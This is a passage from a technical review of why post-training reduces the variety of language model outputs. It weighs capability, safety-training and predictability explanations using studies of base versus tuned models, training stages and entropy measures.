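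Li and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental, because an agent has to reduce uncertainty about its own future while a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty of human text. The trade-off must hold within a single context, because a model with lower entropy than human text can't match the text's distribution. But a model could in principle write predictable answers in a chat and still predict varied text elsewhere, since it can use the format to tell which task it has. Tuned models do change their entropy with the format, but RLHF models have higher log loss on human text, which shows that they don't separate the two tasks completely.

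## Whether larger models are less varied before post-training

If capability alone lowered entropy, larger base models should give less varied answers than smaller ones, because a larger model trained on the same text generally learns more and predicts better. Base models have had no safety training or fine-tuning on example answers, so comparing them by size comes close to isolating the effect of capability.

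If the predictability explanation is right, however, variety should hold steady or rise with size among base models and fall with size among post-trained ones. A base model learns to match the huge range of stories, names and opinions in web text, and a larger model should match that range at least as well as a smaller one. Larger chat models should also match their training data more closely, but that data is a much narrower set of answers. The safety explanation implies nothing about base models, though it would also fit a fall among post-trained ones if larger models learned caution more thoroughly.

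The test works only for open-ended requests. When questions have one right answer, larger models could vary less under any of the explanations, because they answer more questions correctly.

### Larger chat models often repeat themselves more

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) were the first to report, in *NoveltyBench*, that larger chat models often vary less than smaller ones. They gave 1,100 open-ended prompts to 20 chat models and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model at a temperature of 1. Two answers counted as distinct only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names counted as one. A small classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs made these judgements. It agreed with people on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix.

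Larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones in the same family. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average was 5.66 distinct answers out of ten for the 2-billion-parameter model, 3.25 for the 9-billion model and 3.03 for the 27-billion model. Among Meta's Llama models, the average was 6.74 at 1 billion parameters and 2.49 at 70 billion, but 3.20 at 405 billion. GPT-4o also gave slightly more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini. The Llama models came from three different releases, so they may have differed in post-training as well as size.

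Some of the small models' varied answers were of low quality. *NoveltyBench* also has a usefulness score, which gives credit for the quality of each new answer and none for repeats. The smallest Llama model scored only 2.81 out of 10, despite giving the largest number of distinct answers. But the smallest Gemma model scored 4.63 and the largest 3.77, so the larger model's lower variety left out some useful answers.

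Because *NoveltyBench* covered only chat models, it left open whether size itself reduces variety or whether post-training has a stronger effect on larger models.

### Larger base models write more varied stories

Springer and colleagues also tested base models, pairing each with its developer's instruction-tuned version. They used Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. The two models in a pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so differences between them come from post-training.

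Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled the stories on eight attributes, such as genre and location. The average entropy of the labels rose with model size among the base models in both families, but fell among the instruction-tuned models.

The gap remained when Springer and colleagues asked the tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one conversation. Asking for several stories raised the entropy, but not to the level of the base models. Larger tuned models still varied less than smaller ones, except that Llama's entropy stayed roughly level across sizes when the prompt asked for several stories.

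The largest Qwen base model's stories varied more than the smallest's, even though the largest model contains far more knowledge. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the capability explanation.

The result is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that larger base models have narrower next-token distributions on human text. As in the earlier example of answers about a dish, total entropy comes from both the choice of content and the choice of wording.

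A larger model could predict each token with more confidence and still write about a wider range of things. Suppose a small model's stories have 6 bits of entropy in their attributes and, once the attributes are fixed, 3 bits in each of 200 tokens, for a total of 606 bits. A larger model's stories might have 7 bits in their attributes and 2.5 bits per token, for a total of 507 bits.

The evidence that entropy rises with size among base models is weaker than the evidence for a gap between base and tuned models. The base models all continued the same story opening, and only one judge labelled the stories. The labels may also depend on how coherent the stories are. When Springer and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a second judge for one of their own models, the measured entropy fell from 7.39 to 6.41 as the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.1, although a higher temperature makes token choices more random.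 The stories probably became incoherent, and the judge gave many of the incoherent ones the same labels. Small base models also write less coherently, so part of the rise with size may come from greater coherence. The same bias would make the gap between base and tuned models look smaller than it is, since base models usually write less coherently than tuned ones.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

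Among fine-tuned models, larger ones are less varied, which Springer and colleagues attribute to their closer fit to the fine-tuning data. They compared models fine-tuned with different settings, for different lengths of time and on different numbers of examples. Models that gave higher probability to held-out examples of the fine-tuning data wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

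This is consistent with the results of Skobelev and colleagues, because in both studies more training brought the model closer to its data. Their models became about as varied as people after enough examples, but those examples were individual people's survey answers, which vary a great deal.

The link between fit and variety is only a correlation, so Springer and colleagues also changed the training data. They used SimpleStories, 2 million short stories that GPT-4o mini wrote, each labelled with a topic and a persona for its author. From these they built training sets of about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics (2.3, 3.8 or 5.6 bits of entropy), and fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on each set. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics. The same happened when they limited the personas to 8, 12 or 23.

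The model's size, the number of examples and the kind of text were the same throughout, and none of the sets was designed to make the model safer, so neither greater knowledge nor safety training can explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence for the predictability explanation. It shows that training on narrow data can make a model's outputs less varied, but not how much of the lost variety in commercial models comes from such data.

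### Keeping the range of subjects while changing the style

If fine-tuning narrows a model by teaching it which subjects to write about, a method that leaves the choice of subject alone should preserve variety. Springer and colleagues tested this with what they call annotation-anchored training. It treats an answer as the product of two choices:

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), summed over z

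Here z is what the answer is about, R is the probability of choosing that content, and Q is how the model writes it up. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both R and Q. The new method is meant to change only Q and keep R as it was after pretraining.

The researchers split the pretraining documents into chunks and had another model put a few tags before each one, such as its topic, location and the people it mentions. The model being trained learned to predict both the tags and the text. In fine-tuning, each example answer also had tags in front of it, but errors in predicting the tags didn't count towards the loss, so the model got almost no training in which tags to choose. Given a request, the finished model first samples tags, then writes an answer to fit them.

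Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch, with and without the method. They matched the total number of tokens, so tags replaced some ordinary text. Fine-tuning used about 939,000 examples from the open Tulu 3 collection. The average semantic entropy of the stories was as follows.

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
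| Base model pretrained with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored fine-tuning | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

At the largest size, ordinary fine-tuning reduced variety by 1.68 and the anchored method by only 0.26, about 85% less. The two fine-tuned models were almost equally capable. The anchored model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning and 36.4% on school mathematics, while the ordinary model averaged 62.4% and 35.4%. It is therefore hard to attribute the ordinary model's lower variety to greater capability.

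The anchored model's variety depended on its writing the tags first. Without them, the largest model's entropy fell to 7.01, close to the level after ordinary fine-tuning. Another test left the tags out of pretraining, and variety was again close to that level. But that test also counted errors on the tags during fine-tuning, so it changed two things at once.

The size of the benefit depends partly on the judge. When GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, the anchored model was still more varied at every temperature, but its lead at a temperature of 1 was 0.71 instead of 1.42. Some of the anchored model's stories were strange, such as one that began with a soaring crime rate and a sudden decline in the medical field. Among outputs of similar judged quality, though, the anchored model's were still more varied.

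These smaller models support the trend with size less strongly than the released ones do. After ordinary fine-tuning, entropy was about the same at 0.6 and 2.5 billion parameters. As size increased, the drop in entropy from the base model grew from 1.38 to 1.83 and then shrank to 1.68. Among the base models pretrained with tags, the smallest had the most varied outputs. However, the largest model was only about four times the size of the smallest, compared with 144 times for Qwen2.5.

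### Size compared with post-training

Yang and colleagues studied the same question using the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They found that tuning lowered it by a factor of two to five overall. The drop can reach a factor of ten at the start of an answer, where the branching factor fell from about 12 in base models to 1.2 in tuned ones, leaving the tuned model's opening nearly fixed.

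The main comparison covered Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing about a topic without using banned words, and continuing strings of random characters. The ratio between base and tuned models was largest for the random strings, at about ten. Better knowledge is unlikely to explain that drop, because knowledge of the world gives little help in continuing a random string. However, a tuned model may well have learned a standard reply to meaningless input, which would be sensible behaviour.

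Yang and colleagues then ranked four possible influences on the branching factor, namely post-training, model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. For each influence they averaged the branching factor at each setting and took the average absolute difference between settings:

impact = average of |B(setting i) − B(setting j)| over all pairs of settings

They divided each factor's impact by the total to get its share. Post-training had the largest share on every task, near or above 80%. The next largest shares belonged to model size and prompt information for exam questions and news, and to model generation for stories and the banned-words task. More information in the prompt didn't always lower the branching factor, which sometimes rose with more banned words.

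The ranking is good evidence that post-training matters more than the difference between an 8- or 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the absolute value removes the direction of each difference and averaging can hide opposite effects. For example, if the branching factor rose with size from 2.8 to 3.2 in base models and fell from 1.7 to 1.3 in tuned models, the average would be 2.25 at both sizes, and the formula would give size an impact of zero. Springer and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the attributes of stories. The ranking also covers only two sizes in each family, so it can't show a trend, and the shares depend on which settings the researchers chose to compare.

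A model with a higher branching factor also does not necessarily produce more varied texts. Yang and colleagues found no consistent correlation between branching factor and a standard count of distinct word sequences. Their estimates of branching factor rise as more answers are sampled, so the absolute figures are too low, though ratios between a base model and its tuned version should be less affected. They also found no consistent link between the drop in branching factor and how closely the prompts resembled the training data.

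#### Reasoning models and the length of answers

Models trained to reason at length have even lower branching factors than ordinary chat models. Their longer answers could explain this, because the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on. Yang and colleagues tested this by cutting answers to exam questions to the same length. They compared Llama 3 chat models with Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length, including the first few tokens.

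So length can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's models are better at reasoning, and they learned from text that another model wrote in a regular style. Either could explain their lower branching factor.

#### Random text and borrowed openings

A reviewer of the study asked why the branching factor falls during an answer even when the prompt is random characters. To find out, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and tuned models. In a tuned Qwen model, the values were so low that noise obscured the pattern.

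Post-training therefore doesn't cause the decline within an answer. The decline seems to occur whenever a model conditions on its own text, at least with the truncated sampling that Yang and colleagues used. Post-training lowers the whole curve and makes it fall faster after a disruption.

In four invented scenarios, including a chess endgame and a warehouse robot, the model received a message partway through a plan. The branching factor was higher after a message that upset the plan than after one confirming that everything was going as expected, and a message of random characters had a similar effect. The increase was smallest in the most heavily tuned models, and sometimes close to zero. A model that narrowed its outputs only because it had good grounds for one course of action should become less certain when those grounds disappear, so the weak response fits poorly with a pure capability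 explanation.

A base model's entropy can also drop when a tuned model supplies some of its opening words. Yang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, with the 8-billion-parameter chat model supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly, though more slowly on exam questions.

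The chat model was much smaller and presumably held less knowledge, so the larger model is unlikely to have gained any from it. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly steers a model onto predictable paths already present in the base model, often through stock openings such as "Sure". This supports the predictability explanation, but the chat model stepped in exactly where the base model was least certain, so some of the drop may come from skipping the most open choices.

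Yang and colleagues also took answers from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens, and sampled a new ending. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they attribute to the opening having fixed the line of reasoning. This result is harder to interpret, because if a model samples an opening and then continues it using its own probabilities, the result has the same distribution as an ordinary answer, wherever the break falls. Accuracy should therefore stay the same on average, unless the openings were an unrepresentative selection or the sampling settings changed.

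#### The contribution of each stage

OLMo 2's developers published intermediate versions, so Yang and colleagues could measure the branching factor for stories after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

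In these figures, the larger model lost less of its branching factor. If each percentage applies to what remained after the previous stage, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 54% and the 13-billion-parameter model 37%. If both percentages refer to the base model, the losses are 63% and 41%. This is weak evidence against the trend in *NoveltyBench* because it covers only two sizes and one task, and it concerns tokens rather than meanings. It does show that a larger model does not necessarily lose more on every measure.

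In another open pipeline, from the RLHFlow project, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35. Adding either DPO or a standard form of reinforcement learning lowered it further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest outputs lowered it less. How much each stage reduces the branching factor evidently depends on the training recipe. The Olmo 3 study examines this further with more versions of one model.

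### Successive generations of models

Newer models are usually more capable, so a fall in variety across generations might also seem to support the capability explanation. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for such a trend in 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Their study extends *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, in which Wenger and Kenett (2026) found that different models' creative answers resemble each other far more than different people's do.

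Each model answered each of 110 prompts once. Ten prompts asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, a standard psychological test of creativity, and the other 100 were open-ended requests from real users. Patel and colleagues divided the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they compared answers to the same prompt from different developers' models and measured the distance in meaning between them. For the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025.

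Some developers had released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model per developer in each group. The trend was downward every time, which makes it unlikely that a few models produced the result. However, the earliest groups contained few models and so strongly influenced the slope.

With one answer per prompt, the study measures likeness between models and can't show how much any one model's answers vary. Suppose each answer is a vector of length one, and let μ_A and μ_B be the average vectors of two models' answers to a prompt. If the models answer independently,

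average distance = 1 − |μ_A| × |μ_B| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two averages. The length |μ| is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and smaller for a model whose answers vary. With both lengths at 0.8 and cos θ at 0.8, the distance is 0.49. It falls to 0.39 if both models become more repetitive and the lengths rise to 0.87, without their typical answers moving any closer. It also falls to 0.39 if the models stay as varied as before but their typical answers move closer, with cos θ rising to 0.95. Several answers from each model would be needed to tell these apart.

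Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways, including size, training data and post-training, and Patel and colleagues don't treat release date as a cause. Their results could be because better models agree on better answers, but also because developers use similar fine-tuning data or train new models on the outputs of older ones.

One study gives some reason to doubt that the newer answers are converging because they are better. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Polkutta (2025) tested 14 models and found no evidence that creative performance had improved over the previous 18 to 24 months. But the study covers only part of the period, and a creativity test measures only one kind of quality.

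### How size and post-training could interact

The capability explanation is compatible with all the results for base models. A base model is trained to reproduce the variety of human text, so a more capable one should often be more varied. Capability would reduce variety only after post-training had trained the model for a different objective. On this view, size and post-training lower entropy together.

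In one form of this interaction, larger models learn more thoroughly whatever fine-tuning teaches. Suppose two base models go through the fine-tuning described earlier, on stories that use only four of 50 possible names for the hero. After training, the smaller model draws from those four names 70% of the time and from all 50 otherwise, which gives an entropy of about 3.8 bits. The larger model draws from the four names 95% of the time, which gives about 2.4 bits. It has lost more variety because it learns better, although those four names are no better a choice for it than for the smaller model. Had the stories used all 50 names equally, both models would have stayed at 5.6 bits, so the loss depends on the data as well as on capability.

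The interaction could also have a cause that fits the capability explanation better. If post-training pushes models towards the best answer, a larger model may be more certain which answer that is. On 200 science and mathematics questions in Yang and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model got 78.0% right and the chat version 78.5% with mildly restricted sampling (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9). At temperature 1 with no truncation, the base model fell to 63.5% and the chat model only to 75.9%.

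The large base model already favoured the right answers to these questions, so post-training helped mostly by making other answers less likely. It added little to the model's knowledge. With restricted sampling, the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter model still outscored the base version, 63.0% to 54.0%, so post-training had also improved its answers in other ways.

*NoveltyBench* partly supports this reading for open-ended requests. The larger Gemma and Llama models did better when its usefulness score counted only one answer per prompt, but their scores dropped faster than the smaller models' as it gave more weight to further answers. Larger models may therefore give a better first answer but lose other answers that users would value.

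The capability explanation still needs evidence that better answers require less varied outputs. The annotation-anchored models suggest that they don't, since these models kept most of their variety with almost no loss of accuracy. But the largest had only 2.5 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model could do the same.

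## Which training stage lowers entropy, and how much of the loss is errors removed

Post-training happens in stages, so researchers can look for what reduces variety by measuring a model after each stage. Early studies suggested that training on a reward was the cause. In a later study that followed one model family through every stage, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss, and the size of each stage's effect depended on the data.

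A model also gives less varied answers when it stops making mistakes, but that loss of variety is an improvement. On tasks where a program can check the answers, researchers can estimate how much of the loss comes from removing errors.

### Early studies of the reward stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, then measured how much the outputs differed in wording and meaning and how often they contradicted each other. The RLHF models gave better answers, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but their answers to any one prompt varied substantially less.

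Kirk and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts. On some measures, the RLHF models' answers were again more alike, although the effect was smaller. Greater knowledge would not obviously make a model's answers to unrelated questions more similar, so this result fits the predictability explanation better than the capability explanation.

The comparison started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't show how much variety that stage had removed. For summaries, the loss may have been small, because the models were fine-tuned on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on varied human answers brings a model close to human variety. But for the other task, the example answers came from a single model, text-davinci-003.

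In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured variety in models' next-token predictions and in their finished outputs after each step of a controlled training pipeline. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently, so the stage that seems most responsible for the loss can depend on which kind is measured.

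By 2026, researchers had blamed nearly every training stage for the loss of diversity. According to the review in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the loss on creative tasks to the reward step, while other studies attributed narrower stories to DPO and narrower reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. These studies used different models, data and tasks, any of which could explain the disagreement.

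### Olmo 3 after each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but on different data. The other six were RL-Zero models, which go through only the reinforcement-learning stage.

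Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts each, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. They measured variety mainly as the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt, calculated from embeddings. They removed the Think models' written reasoning first, so the figures cover only the final answers.

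The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
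| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the first stage to the training data. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line's examples came from more sources.

However, the developers of the Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, and fine-tuned it again on the broader data. The 38% loss therefore combines a loss of 62 points with a recovery of 24, which means the second round of supervised fine-tuning restored over a third of the variety that the first had removed. The predictability explanation implies such a recovery when the new examples are more varied.

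*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) similarly finds that fine-tuning on model-written text from diverse sources can reduce the narrowing of a model's outputs. But Olmo's two datasets differed in more than the number of sources. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of tool use. And after fine-tuning, the Instruct model's outputs were less varied than the Think model's on two tasks: following formatting instructions and answering difficult requests from real users.

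DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, probably because the Think line had little variety left by then. Some of this loss came with better answers. On one set of news articles, DPO removed 53 points of variety, and the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary rose from 20% to 95%. But on Reddit posts, DPO removed 19 points and the share fell slightly, from 72% to 70%.

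The two lines ended with similar variety, so Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not how far. Because both lines went through the same narrow fine-tuning, they aren't independent tests of that conclusion. A line trained from the base model on only broad data might have ended up more varied.

These results don't suggest that safety training was the main cause. The Think line's fine-tuning removed an average of 68% of variety on the three programming tasks and 58% on the three mathematics tasks, about as much as the 56% it removed on stories. Caution about harmful requests has little to do with algebra, so safety training could explain these losses only if its effect spread far beyond such requests. The study didn't vary the safety data, though, so it can't rule this out.

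The loss also depends on whether we measure wording or meaning. On story prompts, the final Think model scored 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences, up from 0.23 in the base model, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model wrote similar stories in more varied words. Some of the difference in wording may arise because base models tend to repeat phrases within a text.

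This evidence comes from one model family at one size, and from sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. The base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32 at its recommended settings, which use a temperature of 1. Karouzos and colleagues didn't run the tuned models at that temperature, so the share of variety lost could differ under less restricted sampling.

### Answering without written reasoning

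Reasoning before answering could itself have made the Think models' answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once.

The paper concludes that variety didn't recover on any task, but its published figures show an exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where the final Think model's average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. The judge preferred them to the reference 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. On the other 12 tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

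On most tasks, the narrowing doesn't depend on the model reasoning its way to the same answer each time. Without reasoning, its accuracy on algebra problems fell from 77% to 49%, but the average distance between its answers hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.064. If the answers had been alike only because the model knew how to solve the problems, they should have spread out when it got more problems wrong.

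The embeddings probably missed some of the spread, because two worked solutions can be almost identical except for the final number. A separate measure of contradiction between answers did rise, from 0.73 to 0.91. So the model seems to have kept writing the same kind of solution while reaching more varied wrong answers. The capability explanation, which concerns the final answer, and the predictability explanation, which concerns the surrounding text, may both be partly right here.

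### Separating lost errors from lost correct answers

To estimate how much of the lost variety consisted of errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance twice, once between all answers to a prompt (Dₐ) and once between the correct answers only (D_c). The total loss then splits into two parts:

loss in Dₐ = loss in D_c + loss in (Dₐ − D_c)

The paper calls the loss in D_c genuine narrowing, because the correct answers have become more alike. The rest of the loss comes from fewer or less varied errors.

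Suppose a base model gives four answers to a problem, two of them correct. The correct answers are 0.2 apart, and each of the other five pairs is 0.4 apart. The mean distance between all answers, Dₐ, is (0.2 + 5 × 0.4)/6 = 0.37, and the mean distance between correct answers, D_c, is 0.2. After training, all four answers are correct and every pair is 0.1 apart, so both measures are 0.1. Dₐ has fallen by 0.27. Narrowing among correct answers accounts for 0.1 of that, and removing the errors accounts for the other 0.17, or about 62%.

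Karouzos and colleagues applied this split to six tasks with checkable answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, three sets of problems test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the averages they published for the base and final models.

| Task | Genuine narrowing, as reported | Genuine narrowing, from published averages |
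|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

The large disagreement on MBPP suggests that the two parts may have been swapped, so that the reported 38% is the share due to errors. If so, most of the loss on MBPP was genuine narrowing, and HumanEval is the only one of the six tasks where removing errors explains most of the loss.

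HumanEval is also the task on which the split is least reliable. Calculating D_c requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's figure covers only the problems it answered correctly at least twice, while the tuned models' figures cover many more. The base model solved few problems, but the paper reports its accuracy inconsistently, as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. Training data also overlapped with several of the tests, including HumanEval, though Karouzos and colleagues found similar patterns on tests without this overlap.

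For the programming tasks, they also compared the structure of correct programs, ignoring variable names. On HumanEval, the average structural distance was 0.59 for the base model, 0.53 for Think and 0.59 for Instruct. On MBPP, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. This suggests that the structural variety of correct programs fell considerably on MBPP but hardly at all on HumanEval.

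The capability explanation accounts well for the share of the entropy loss that comes from removing errors. It accounts less well for the narrowing among correct answers, especially on IFEval, where an answer only has to follow instructions about format to count as correct. Many different texts can do that, so a model's answers can all be correct without being alike.

The split can't be applied to stories or opinions, because they have no correct answer to check against. Judges preferred both final models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, yet the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. That preference doesn't show that the stories had to become so similar to improve.

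### Variety among good answers

A user who wants several ideas cares about how many different good ones a model produces. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this effective semantic diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the inputs but not what the program should do with them. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if they gave different outputs. The basic score is

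number of different valid programs / number of programs sampled

Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and 18 of those do different things, for a score of 0.18. A tuned model also writes 100, of which 90 run and 45 of those do different things, for a score of 0.45. The tuned model provides more usable variety, but the share of its working programs that are distinct has fallen from 90% to 50%.

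Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Preference-tuned models, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning, often looked less varied on measures that ignored quality. But they had higher effective diversity than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning, in both programming and creative writing. In programming, the preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied, but the models scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

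The researchers also scored pairs of programs so that they could compare sets of different sizes, but this score can count errors as diversity. The published rule treats a valid program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote the same valid program half the time and broken programs the rest of the time would score just over 0.5, although it had produced only one distinct valid program.

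These findings are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, because preference tuning can increase the number of good ideas a user gets while narrowing the range of good outputs. The increase supports the capability explanation, since the tuned models are better at writing programs that work. The narrowing among valid programs needs another explanation, because a program didn't have to do any particular thing to be valid.

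#### Several views in one answer

Answers can also become more alike because each one covers more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, distinguish two ways a model can represent a range of views. It can give different views on different runs (distributional pluralism) or several reasonable views in every answer (Overton pluralism). If a model shifts from the first to the second, its output entropy falls even though each answer contains more views.

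One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. The chat model's answers shared more words with each other. Average similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended questions and from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial ones. The chat model's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words on the controversial questions, compared with 37 for the base model. Long answers tend to share more words whatever they are about, so length may account for some of the increase in similarity.

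GPT-4 then judged whether the chat model's answer covered everything in each of the base model's answers. When a base answer contained something the chat answer left out, the base answer was usually unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

This applies Christiano's "Probably" to whole arguments, and it is one of the better reasons to think lower entropy can be harmless. It works best for advice and debate, where a single answer can include several views, and not for a joke or a baby's name, which can't include its alternatives.

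Lake and colleagues also showed the base model three example questions with good answers, without any further training. Similarity among its answers to the open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half the way to the chat model's level. On the controversial questions it rose from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the way. The examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give, since three unrelated examples can't have taught it much about the new questions. This part of the narrowing therefore fits the predictability explanation. The answers also became longer and much more helpful, which suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge needed to answer well.

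With further prompting, including hints about the content, the base model could produce answers about as similar to a chat model's as chat models' answers were to each other. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures useful behaviour already present in the base model without extending it. But because the hints came from the chat model's answers, the result doesn't show that the base model would have chosen the same content by itself.

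Karouzos and colleagues say that the loss of variety is partly quality control and partly harmful, in proportions that depend on the task. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They found that models' outputs were much narrower than the available training data. For programming this could be an improvement, because models more often wrote efficient code. But models also wrote only positive reviews of books that readers had mixed opinions about, which misrepresents those opinions even if every review is well written.

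### Training with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps test the safety explanation, because a program that checks an algebra answer doesn't reward caution or politeness. If outputs become less varied at this stage, rewarding safe behavior can't be the cause.

Some fall in entropy is unavoidable when accuracy rises. With p as the probability of a correct solution, the earlier formula for harmful and harmless outputs becomes

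H = h(p) + p × H(correct) + (1 − p) × H(wrong)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether a solution will be correct. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, using four methods equally often, and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is 3.52 bits. If training raises p to 90% and changes nothing else, entropy falls to 2.57 bits. If the model also settles on one method, entropy falls to 0.77 bits, and about two thirds of the total loss comes from dropping correct methods. Accuracy is the same in both cases.

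The Instruct line of Olmo 3 shows that these changes don't always occur together. The table compares the model before and after the reinforcement-learning stage, using results from Karouzos and colleagues. The last column gives the average distance in meaning between answers.

| Task | Correct on first attempt | Correct at least once in 16 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 77% → 80% | 96% → 95% | 0.141 → 0.078 |
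| Algebra | 51% → 71% | 82% → 81% | 0.071 → 0.057 |
| Geometry | 23% → 43% | 55% → 63% | 0.096 → 0.101 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73% → 81% | 97% → 98% | 0.095 → 0.093 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 33% → 38% | 54% → 53% | 0.073 → 0.069 |

During reinforcement learning, accuracy on geometry nearly doubled while variety rose slightly. On the word problems, accuracy rose by only three points while variety fell by almost half. Nearly all of that loss was among correct answers, whose average distance fell from 0.137 to 0.074. This suggests that greater capability did not cause most of the narrowing, because if it had, the tasks with the biggest gains in accuracy should have lost the most variety. However, DPO had unexpectedly raised variety on the word problems just before, so reinforcement learning may have partly reversed an unusual change.

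#### Success over many attempts

The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, known as pass@k, helps to tell new ability from greater reliability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

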